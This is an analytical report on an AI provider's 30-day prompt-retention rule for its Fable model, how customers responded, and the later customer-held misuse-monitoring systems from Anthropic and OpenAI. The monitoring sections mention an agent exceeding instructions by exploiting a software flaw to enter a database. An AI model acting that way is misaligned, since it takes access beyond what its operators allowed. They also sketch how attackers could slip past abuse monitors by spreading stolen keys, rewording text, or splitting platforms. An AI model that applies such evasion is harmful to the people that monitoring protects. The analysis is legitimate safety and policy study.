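A company that wants both Fable and ZDR can divide its work between them. On Anthropic's own API, an administrator creates a new workspace, selects 30-day retention for it and accepts extra contract terms, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Every other workspace keeps ZDR. The change usually applies to new requests immediately and does not affect earlier ones. The administrator cannot make this change in the default workspace, which follows the organisation-wide retention setting.

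The separation then depends on API keys, because each key belongs to a workspace. If a program requests Fable with a key from a ZDR workspace, it gets an error and no harm is done. But if someone gives the Fable workspace's key to a program that handles confidential records, Anthropic stores those records for 30 days, even if the program only uses Opus 4.8.

On Bedrock, a company would not have that problem with Opus, because AWS does not store Opus data under any setting. But it still has to stop staff from sending the wrong data to Fable. InfoQ reports that after the launch, AWS recommended using a separate Bedrock project for Fable and leaving production work under zero retention. According to AWS's November documentation, projects exist on only one of Bedrock's two interfaces. A company using the other interface has to change the retention setting for a whole account in a given region,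 so it would probably want a separate account for Fable. Farris suggested blocking retention across the company and making exceptions only for accounts with an approved use and a signed data processing agreement. That is more work than a single setting, but it prevents one developer from making the retention decision for everyone.

Programming tools divided the work by model. GitHub (2026) left Fable off by default for Copilot's business customers, and turning it on counted as an administrator's acknowledgment of the 30-day storage. Requests to other Claude models stayed under ZDR. Cursor, a rival programming tool, did much the same. In *Question about Claude Fable 5 retention and impact on other models* (rohlandj), a thread on Cursor's forum, the company confirmed that users who never select Fable are unaffected, but said that customers who supply their own Anthropic key still have to accept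 the storage.

This is convenient for administrators, but whoever picks a model from the menu has to do much of the sorting. A developer might spend an hour with Opus on a bug that involves customer records, get stuck and switch to Fable. Because agents resend earlier material, Fable would probably receive the whole hour's work, and Anthropic would store it.

Harvey also left the decision to its customers. It warned them that the storage differed from commitments in their existing agreements and offered Fable only to those who opted in. Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026) lists the model as having no ZDR, possible human review, no HIPAA compliance, and storage and processing in the United States. A European law firm therefore had to consider where its data would go as well as the 30-day retention. Warning customers and letting them opt in is how a supplier ought to handle such a change,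 and it addresses Forrester's worry that software companies would adopt Fable without telling anyone.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company makes booking software for dental clinics and gives its programming agents 1,000 difficult tasks a month. It sorts the tasks by what the agent needs to see.

| Tasks a month | What the agent needs to see | Where the company sends the work |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | The company's own code and invented test data | Fable 5, in a workspace with 30-day storage |
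| 300 | Error logs or database records with patients' names | Opus 4.8, in a workspace with ZDR |
| 200 | Code owned by a client whose contract bars outside AI providers | An open-weight model on the company's own servers |

The rule doesn't affect the last 200 tasks, which could never go to Anthropic. If JetBrains' pass rates apply to the other 800, Opus alone would solve about 226, Fable alone about 354, and the divided system about 306. The company would therefore get 80 of the 128 extra successes that Fable could provide, without storing any patient's name at Anthropic.

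However, sorting the 800 tasks would take a developer 40 hours a month at three minutes each, or half an hour for every extra success. The company would do better to classify each collection of code and each database once, then sort tasks by the code and data they use. It could also replace the patients' names in its logs with invented ones. If that made 200 of the 300 sensitive tasks safe for Fable, the company would solve about 32 more tasks.

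The sorting also fails if a Fable agent can reach the patient database, so the company has to run that agent on a machine without the database password. Anthropic also still stores the company's own source code, which is acceptable when the code is ordinary booking software but would not be for a company in Rao's position.

Dividing the work may be too much trouble for a company with 20 programmers and one product. It suits larger companies that already separate their systems, but it works poorly for law firms or consultancies, where nearly every useful task involves a client's documents.

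### Accepting the rule

Many businesses that accepted the rule had little to decide, because Anthropic already stored their data for up to 30 days. Public statements from companies that would have preferred ZDR are rarer, but JetBrains made one on 13 August. Its technology chief, Vladislav Tankov, said in an interview with Anthropic that "we'd prefer zero data retention" but that he saw no other way for Anthropic to understand what users had asked and where a classifier had gone wrong. He called the storage "a fair tradeoff" for access to the model.

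Anthropic published the interview to promote Fable, so it was unlikely to choose a customer who had refused. Tankov's statement is still useful because he admits the drawback and gives a reason for accepting it. JetBrains used Opus as its dependable everyday model and Fable for problems its engineers did not know how to solve. On its first attempt, Fable almost completed a text editor component that the company had tried to build several times over the years.

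JetBrains also risks more than most software companies because it uses Fable to look for vulnerabilities in its own products, which by its count 88 of the world's 100 largest companies use. The stored outputs therefore probably describe flaws that JetBrains has not yet fixed, and a thief could use these against its customers. Such work is also likely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier, and Anthropic may then keep the text for up to two years. JetBrains may well be right to accept this risk, since attackers will be searching its products with similar models, but any company that uses Fable for security testing should take into account the risk of having its findings stored.

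Tankov accepted the rule on the condition that people review only the most serious flagged cases. Anthropic's later help page sets a lower bar for review than the June one, so a company that accepted the rule on the same understanding should put the condition in its contract.

A company that accepts the rule for all its work doesn't have to sort that work or risk sending data to the wrong workspace. But it also gives up ZDR for the older models, at least on Anthropic's own API. This makes sense if the company has few confidential records or if most of its work needs Fable. If it uses Fable for only one task in ten, data from the other nine is stored for no benefit.

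### Switching to another provider

Companies that switched to OpenAI still needed its approval for zero data retention (ZDR), according to *Where Your Legal AI Data Actually Goes*, a comparison by Vaquill AI, which sells legal AI. But approved customers could keep ZDR for OpenAI's best models, while Anthropic normally refused it for Fable. Microsoft promised customers who bought OpenAI models through its Azure cloud that OpenAI could not see their prompts, though Microsoft itself could store some of them to monitor for abuse.

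Some Bedrock customers heard in the summer that OpenAI's models were also subject to 30-day storage, which is partly right. OpenAI's guide to its models on Bedrock, whose feature list dates from 13 July, describes storage for two purposes. AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. Separately, when a customer uses the Responses API, one of the ways to call the models, AWS by default keeps each input and output for 30 days so that the customer can retrieve it later.

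A customer that never changed the default could therefore have as much text in storage as a Fable customer. But it could turn off the storage meant for its own convenience, leaving only the flagged traffic stored. To remove that too, it had to ask AWS for full ZDR, which AWS considered separately for each account and model. AWS did not pass the text to OpenAI in either case.

The table compares what AWS stored for safety purposes for four choices on Bedrock, plus an open-weight model that a company runs itself.

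| Model | Text stored for safety | Could the model's developer receive it in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | All of it, for 30 days | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | No |
| OpenAI's GPT models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | No |
| OpenAI's open-weight models on Bedrock | None, under AWS's November terms | No |
| Any open-weight model on the company's own computers | Only what the company decides to keep | No |

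The entry for OpenAI's open-weight models comes from the list of exceptions in AWS's documentation on abuse detection. It shows that a company does not need its own hardware to use an open-weight model without safety storage. But a company that uses an open-weight model through another firm's website or API is sending its prompts to that firm, and has to check the firm's terms just as it would check Anthropic's. A company can avoid an outside supplier only by running the model itself, which requires hardware and staff to keep it working.

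Switching to OpenAI became easier for Bedrock customers in early June, when AWS began offering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 there and customers could try them under their existing AWS accounts. According to Yun, who writes for AWS's news blog, GPT-5.5 was available only in the Ohio region at first. This was little help to companies that had to keep their data in Europe. By mid-July, Bedrock also offered the newer GPT-5.6.

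Switching also meant using a less capable model. In June, Fable outperformed GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. A company that left Anthropic would also have had to rewrite the instructions and repeat the tests it had built around Claude. For companies that objected only to the data storage, staying on Opus 4.8 was usually simpler. Switching made more sense for companies that also disliked Anthropic's prices or feared it as a competitor.

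Shopifreaks's summary of the Wall Street Journal's July article reports that many founders had moved budgets to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which cost far less. Another summary, 卜's *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, dates the founders' serious interest in those models to the launch of Claude Design in April. That was before the rule existed, so the rule can have been at most an additional reason to switch.

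By September some large companies were limiting their use of several AI providers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays a report by The Information, traces the concerns to Anthropic's June rule. Some companies demanded assurances about their data, and others restricted which models employees could use and for which tasks. But they also distrusted OpenAI, and their main fear was that the providers would train on their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do not do this by default under enterprise contracts. Anthropic's rule seems to have made customers more worried about AI providers in general, which would have limited how much OpenAI gained from it.

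### Whether Anthropic lost business

Anthropic lost some use of Fable because of the rule. In its September announcement, the company conceded that many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult to use models with data retention", though they generally understood the reason for it. Anthropic had little reason to invent this admission, which fits the decisions at Microsoft and UT Dallas. It also probably wouldn't have built a replacement within three months if no customers had objected.

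It is much harder to say whether Anthropic lost customers or a noticeable amount of money. Companies that refused Fable and stayed on Opus 4.8 still paid Anthropic, as did those that divided their work. Microsoft's restriction, for example, let its staff keep using every other Claude model. Companies that left entirely would have hurt Anthropic most, but none of the organisations named above is known to have left because of the rule.

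The dates also make the rule's effect difficult to measure. Fable was on sale for three days in June, then unavailable until 1 July. Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR from 1 September, so the rule applied without that exception for only about nine weeks. Many large companies take longer than that to approve a new supplier, let alone replace one. A drop in Fable use in late June would reflect only the government's order to take it off the market, and a customer that hesitated in July might have feared another withdrawal.

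Price was another reason for customers to hold back. At launch, Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*. JetBrains found it more expensive per token than earlier models, though sometimes cheaper per completed task because it needed fewer steps. When Anthropic announced the September changes, it said it was responding to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards", according to CX Today. Anthropic changed all three at about the same time, so a rise in sales that autumn would not show which change had caused it.

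Several customers also had reasons unrelated to Fable. Microsoft was already ending its employees' Claude Code licences on 30 June and moving them to its own Copilot tools, probably partly to save money, as TechRadar suggests. In March Anthropic sued the Pentagon for blacklisting its models as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic executives said the designation could cost billions in revenue, according to FStech. 卜 mentions a Reddit post claiming that the US government had ordered some companies to stop using all Anthropic products by 31 August. The post is poor evidence, but if it was true, those companies would have left whatever the retention terms were.

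There is little sign that Anthropic lost much business overall. On 29 July, at the height of the backlash, *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) still described it as the most valuable startup in the world. But that valuation reflects what investors expected of the whole company, so it would not show a moderate loss of business from hospitals and banks.

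Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another hint in October, in a public reply to a critic. He listed decisions that had helped safety at a high commercial cost, including strict biology filters and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, and the summary does not include the 30-day rule. This suggests, but only weakly, that the rule was not among Anthropic's most expensive safety decisions. Anthropic was by then replacing the rule for many of the customers who had objected, and Amodei had little reason to boast about an unpopular policy.

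Company-wide revenue could not settle the question either. Suppose that a fifth of a provider's revenue comes from customers with ZDR, and that a quarter of those customers refuse a new model on which they would have spent 20% more. The provider forgoes revenue equal to 1% of its total, too little to detect in a fast-growing company's quarterly results. If the same customers left altogether, it would lose 5%, which is serious but still easy to confuse with the effect of a price change or a rival's new model.

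By late October, Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document that a company gives US regulators before selling shares to the public. Warnings in such filings are weak evidence of lost sales, because companies list possible harms as well as actual ones. Surveys that track which AI companies businesses pay could miss lost sales, because they would still count a bank that refused Fable but kept Opus as an Anthropic customer.

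Anthropic could get a better answer from its own records by comparing customers that had ZDR in June with similar customers that did not. Both groups faced the same prices, the same withdrawal and the same rival models, but only customers with ZDR had to give it up to use Fable. If 60% of the customers without ZDR had adopted Fable by the end of August, but only 35% of those with it, the rule would be the most likely reason for most of the difference. Anthropic would have to compare companies in the same industry, such as banks with banks, because companies that negotiate ZDR are more cautious to begin with.

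A second comparison is possible in September, when some ZDR customers could use Fable without the storage. Harvey told its customers on 1 September that eligible ones could use both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention for a limited time, though they still had to opt in and Anthropic still processed everything in the United States. Any law firms that refused Fable in July but turned it on in September had probably objected to the storage, while those that still refused were probably more concerned about something else, such as the price or the location. Some firms may have turned on Fable 5.1 for its new abilities instead, but Anthropic could look separately at those that turned on Fable 5.

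OpenAI had announced an arrangement similar to Anthropic's replacement in August, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes. Even if few customers had left by then, Anthropic had reason to worry that more would leave once a competitor offered them both monitoring and control of their own data.

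## Whether misuse can be caught when the customer holds the data

Much of the dispute over the 30-day rule would go away if Anthropic could look for misuse across many requests without holding the text. In September 2026 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) to try to do that, two weeks after OpenAI previewed a similar system. Both companies want the customer to store the text and automated systems to read it there.

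### From the August reports to the November beta

OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called the move "an immediate competitive wedge" against Anthropic. By the next day there were reports that Anthropic was preparing something similar, and Sholto Douglas appeared to confirm this. Later that month Dario Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic's new system would help keep Salesforce's customer data private while the company maintained its safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

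Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, and says it spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as systemically important worldwide. OpenAI's preview came less than two weeks before the announcement, which was too little time to consult that many companies. The preview may have affected when Anthropic announced EFS, but it probably wasn't why Anthropic designed the system.

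Because EFS was not ready in September, Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later extended it to Fable 5.2. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described the changes to retention and price as a bigger win for customers than the new models' abilities.

The public beta opened on 23 November, the date of Bonifacic's (2026) report, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The report's summary says that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, though more exactly they keep them in storage that they rent from a cloud company and control themselves.

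### Who could use Fable in December 2026

The new arrangements added to the June rule without repealing it. In early December, a company's options for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 depended on which permissions it had.

| Organisation | Terms for using Fable |
|---|---|
| Any commercial customer | 30-day storage |
| ZDR customer without special permission | 30-day storage in a separate workspace, with ZDR on older models elsewhere |
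| Customer with temporary ZDR | No storage, but only for its own internal applications |
| Business using another company's product built on Claude | No storage if the product's maker has agreed this with Anthropic and the business is eligible |
| Customer in the EFS beta | Storage in the customer's own cloud account |

Mythos 5.2 and its predecessors remained limited to approved partners. Although the beta was called public, Anthropic still decided which organisations were eligible. Its request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that filling it in does not guarantee access.

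Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that EFS was available directly from Anthropic, on Amazon Bedrock, on Claude Platform on AWS and on Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry. AWS's terms of early November ended Bedrock customers' temporary zero data retention on 31 December.

By 4 December, Anthropic had renamed the old guarantee "Legacy ZDR" in its API documentation and called the new one "EFS ZDR". Under EFS ZDR, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. A company that has promised its clients "zero data retention" should check which guarantee its contract describes.

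### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic and uses it to review loan files. With all the EFS options turned on, the process is roughly this:

1. The bank sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption key, access rules and audit log. It can use Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, depending on how it buys Claude.
2. An employee's agent sends a loan file to Fable. Misuse classifiers check the request as it arrives, as they do under the older form of ZDR.
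3. Anthropic's systems send the prompt and output to the bank's storage. Anthropic calls these records "Sealed Safety Data". According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says it keeps no copy after the transfer.
4. Automated systems read a "rolling window" of the bank's recent traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a credential.
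5. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect it from the bank's storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software it already uses to track security alerts.
6. The Safety Case contains no prompts or outputs, so the team looks up the text in the bank's own records and decides what to do. No Anthropic employee has to review it.

On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the text stays within its systems. A customer that has approved AWS but not Anthropic can therefore use EFS without sending its text to a new supplier.

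Anthropic does not give the length of the rolling window in its announcement. On Bedrock it may be 30 days, since AWS will store text for up to that long once the temporary ZDR ends. The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic presumably still sets a minimum, since the monitoring would have almost nothing to compare if a customer deleted everything overnight.

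Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing, writing, reading and moving the data. These costs should be small. A large customer that sends 100,000 requests a day, each with 100,000 tokens, would produce about 1,200 gigabytes of text a month. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte, the customer would pay $24 a month. If moving data out of its cloud account costs 9 cents per gigabyte, reading all the text once would add $108, and reading the full month's text every day would add about $3,200 a month. Processing the same input with Fable 5 would cost about $3 million a month at the model's launch price, before discounts.

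For some customers, the bigger drawback is losing features. Under EFS ZDR, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and does not run Claude Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. On Covered Models, a customer that also uses its own encryption key loses structured outputs, which force Claude's answers into a fixed data format. A bank that processes thousands of loan files overnight in batches would have to rebuild that system. The API does not necessarily block other features, such as file uploads, that store data with Anthropic under their own rules.

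The two-year exception for flagged sessions may also apply under EFS, since the documentation lists it under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". This would be consistent with keeping no copy after the transfer if Anthropic sets flagged text aside beforehand. A bank should ask whether the exception applies to EFS, and who can read the text Anthropic keeps, before relying on the promise that no Anthropic employee will review its data.

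### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system starts in much the same way. A customer with ZDR keeps its prompts and outputs on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes an option for customers that do not want to run the storage themselves. OpenAI would store the text but encrypt it with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

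The two systems differ most in what happens after they flag suspected misuse. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse, but none of the text. It can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. If the customer thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose to share the relevant text.

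The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, at the time of the preview, outsiders could not check that the system could trace patterns without staff reading the text. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and by early November its documentation referred to one. A white paper lets specialists criticise the design, but they would need an independent audit to know that OpenAI follows it.

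The November documentation also shows that OpenAI kept powers that the August preview did not emphasise. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from particular customers on particular models after telling them in writing. It can then store their text on its own servers, encrypted and normally closed to human reviewers. It can instead keep the text its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

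| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Public beta for eligible organisations from 23 November | Previewed on 19 August and in OpenAI's documentation by early November |
| Where the text is | The customer's own cloud account | Storage the customer controls, or OpenAI's servers under a separate option |
| Encryption keys | The customer's, if it turns this option on | The customer's, including for the option on OpenAI's servers as previewed |
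| What reads the text | Automated systems run by Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case without prompts or outputs | A full alert |
| What the developer receives | Flags go directly to the customer, with no Anthropic review required | The category and severity of the suspected misuse |
| What the developer may still keep | Flagged sessions, for up to two years | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and more if it withdraws ZDR |

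OpenAI's promise does not apply everywhere its models are sold. Under Google Cloud's terms as of 23 November, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for all versions of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, as it does for Claude Fable. A customer can avoid this only if the developer offers ZDR for the model and approves the project. A company that switched to OpenAI because of the June rule could therefore have faced much the same retention on Google Cloud.

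### When the customer is the victim

Sending flags to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's API key or an employee is misusing its account, because the customer wants to stop the misuse and has better information than Anthropic. If a flag shows that an engineer's key was used to scan another company's servers, the security team can find out whether the engineer was on holiday, whether a client had paid for the test, and which laptop held the key. An Anthropic reviewer would have to guess most of this from the text.

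The same is true of an agent that exceeds its instructions. An agent told to fix a report might exploit a software flaw to get into a database it has no permission to use. This would look like an attack to an outsider, but the company can see what it asked the agent to do.

Customers still have to deal with false alarms. At the rates in the earlier worked example, a company with 50,000 ordinary users and 100 security testers would get about 2 false alarms from the ordinary users and 55 from the testers. Its staff might soon dismiss any flag from a tester, which would make a tester's key the best one to steal. The company could avoid this by telling the monitoring system about planned tests, or by checking each flag against a list of them.

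The customer also has to act quickly. In a case Anthropic disclosed, an intruder took over a company's cloud systems in three hours, so a flag raised on Friday evening and not read until Monday would come too late to stop a similar attack. An intruder with that much control might also be able to delete the stored records and the Safety Cases, so a company using EFS should keep them in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

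### When the customer is the wrongdoer

The design is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. The studio that ran thousands of AI personas on its dating apps already knew they were not human. If it had used EFS, the Safety Case would have gone to the people running the scheme and warned them that they had been detected.

Once a flag is raised, Anthropic says, the customer's "people take it from there". Anthropic runs the detection for customers that buy from it directly, so it could presumably learn, without reading any of the text, that a customer has had twenty Safety Cases in a month. The biggest gap in the published design is that the announcement does not describe such a signal or say what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored the flags.

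Anthropic's main protection is its choice of customers. Large banks, hospitals and law firms are unlikely to be fronts for criminals, and they have a lot to lose if they are caught. Anthropic also checks each request as it arrives, which should stop some of the worst ones. But a respectable company may still give untrustworthy people access to its service. The life scientists with covert access to Claude got some of that access through partners with ZDR.

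This will matter more as Anthropic extends EFS to companies that serve Claude to their own users. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, and the data company Snowflake both supported the September announcement. If one of Snowflake's customers misused Claude, Snowflake would have good reason to act, because Anthropic could cut off its access, but it would also have reason to hesitate before accusing a paying customer.

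A customer might also ignore a flag without being a criminal. A bank will respond promptly to an intruder who is after the bank's money, but it may be slower if the intruder is using its key to attack an unrelated company abroad. Investigating takes the bank time, and most of the benefit goes to someone else.

OpenAI's design deals with these cases better because OpenAI gets its own signal. If a customer does nothing about repeated severe flags, OpenAI can suspend it or withdraw ZDR. But OpenAI has to act on a label it cannot check. A security company with many false alarms might have to choose between losing access and showing OpenAI a client's confidential files. OpenAI promises notice before it withdraws ZDR, which is fair to innocent customers but gives guilty ones time to stop or leave.

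When AWS's systems detect a possible violation on Bedrock, AWS may ask the customer to explain, and it can suspend a customer that does not respond. Anthropic could add a similar rule to EFS without reading anyone's prompts. It could require customers to close each serious Safety Case within a set time and give a reason, and suspend those that never do.

### Patterns across different customers

EFS can compare accounts within one company, where hundreds of employees and programs may each have their own. Comparing accounts across companies is harder when each company holds its own text, encrypted with its own key.

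Suppose a thief spreads an attack over keys stolen from 20 companies, much as the French-speaking activist rotated between keys. If Anthropic held all the text, it could notice that 20 unrelated companies had sent the same odd instructions. Under EFS, a system that examined each company separately would probably miss the pattern.

Anthropic could instead compare codes calculated from the text. Google Cloud describes a method of this kind for a version of its Gemini 4 model that has looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google stores the logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and creates "anonymized shingles" from them to analyse usage patterns. A shingle is a short run of text that overlaps with the next one. A system that turns each shingle into a code can measure how much two texts have in common by counting the codes they share.

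Shingles survive rewording better than a single code for the whole prompt. A 100-word instruction contains 96 overlapping runs of five words, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves the other 91 matching. An attacker can defeat the method by changing every fifth word, which is easy with an AI model. The codes also reveal a little about the text, since anyone who suspects that a customer used a particular sentence can calculate its codes and look for them. Google's description does not show that it compares different customers' codes in this way, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain how EFS would.

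This weakness may be less serious than it appears, because many of the large campaigns that Anthropic disclosed used fake or resold accounts. Those accounts would not qualify for EFS, so Anthropic would still store their text. To exploit the gap, an attacker would need keys from several approved companies and would have to use each one lightly, which is possible but harder than opening thousands of fake accounts.

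Attackers could also divide their work between platforms. AWS monitors Bedrock and Google monitors the service it manages, so the records of such a campaign might be split between the two companies. The June rule had much the same problem once AWS took over storage and review in September. The companies could share warnings about particular attack methods, which would reveal less than sharing customers' text.

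EFS would still allow running a new classifier over old traffic, which the earlier discussion found to be the best use of stored text. The records are in the customer's cloud account, and the customer could keep them for a year. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic will not train models or classifiers on EFS data, so it cannot use a hospital's wrongly blocked questions to improve the classifier that blocked them unless the hospital shares them separately.

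### The copy that still exists

EFS requires companies to keep a copy of their prompts, which the older form of ZDR did not. The copy may contain passwords, patients' names and unreleased plans from every department. A thief who breaks into the company's storage can take all of it, and the other side in a lawsuit can ask for it. A small company with no security team might be safer using Anthropic's storage than its own.

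A company could reasonably object that EFS is not zero retention. If its contract with a client says that nobody may record the client's data, EFS does not help. EFS also only partly helps a company that fears Anthropic as a competitor. When the company buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic's software still reads the text, and the company has to trust that the software sends back only safety signals.

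For the banks, who holds the data matters more than whether a copy exists. Anthropic says banks told it that adding another trusted holder of data would mean notifying all their customers, updating contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits. They also needed any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, because their rules restrict who may see certain information. They already monitored employees for misconduct and wanted help doing the same for agents.

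The best-known endorsement is from Munish Kumar Sharma, whom Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies as head of information security at Wells Fargo. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," he said, adding that this division lets the bank meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, said eight of its members had helped define who would hold the data and the keys. The payments company Stripe planned to keep its conversation logs in its own AWS environment.

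Anthropic chose these statements for its own announcement, and most of the customers had not yet used the product in production, so the statements are poor evidence that EFS detects misuse. They are better evidence of what had been stopping these companies, because a bank has little reason to publicly praise keeping custody of its data if it really objects to any storage at all. They also fit events earlier in the summer, when Microsoft and UT Dallas were worried mainly about their obligations to protect other people's data.

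The reply is therefore convincing for large regulated companies, which helped design the system and already keep extensive records, but less so for a 20-person software company that chose ZDR to avoid looking after a sensitive archive.

### What the temporary ZDR implies

In its August risk report, Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential". Eighteen days later, it let some customers use Fable without retention, though the replacement wasn't ready. By early December, the exemption had been available for more than thirteen weeks, longer than the rule had been in force before the exemption, and Anthropic had extended it to a newer model.

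This weakens the claim that retention was necessary. A possible defence is that it was necessary only for customers Anthropic did not know well. If 1 customer in 10,000 is malicious overall but only 1 in a million among screened banks, exempting the banks adds little risk. The restriction to internal applications fits this defence, because it keeps out a bank's customers and other outsiders. Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption in response to misuse, and it still checks every request as it arrives.

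But that defence conflicts with Anthropic's argument that even an honest bank needs monitoring, because a thief can use the bank's key without being screened. During the exemption, someone with a stolen key from an eligible company could spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests, and Anthropic would have no stored text in which to find the pattern.

Anthropic may have accepted a few months of extra risk to keep its customers, while still believing that retention was a valuable safeguard. It earns most of its revenue from businesses, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was offering its customers ZDR. If it did accept that risk, retention would be useful, but "essential" would be too strong a word.

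No disaster is known to have happened during the exemption, but this is weak evidence either way, because serious attacks through any one group of customers are probably rare and the exemption removed some of the records that would reveal them. EFS should soon provide better evidence. If its first months produce many confirmed cases of stolen keys that checks on single requests had missed, Anthropic will have good reason to say that the exempted customers had been at risk. It could publish the number of cases without revealing any customer's text.
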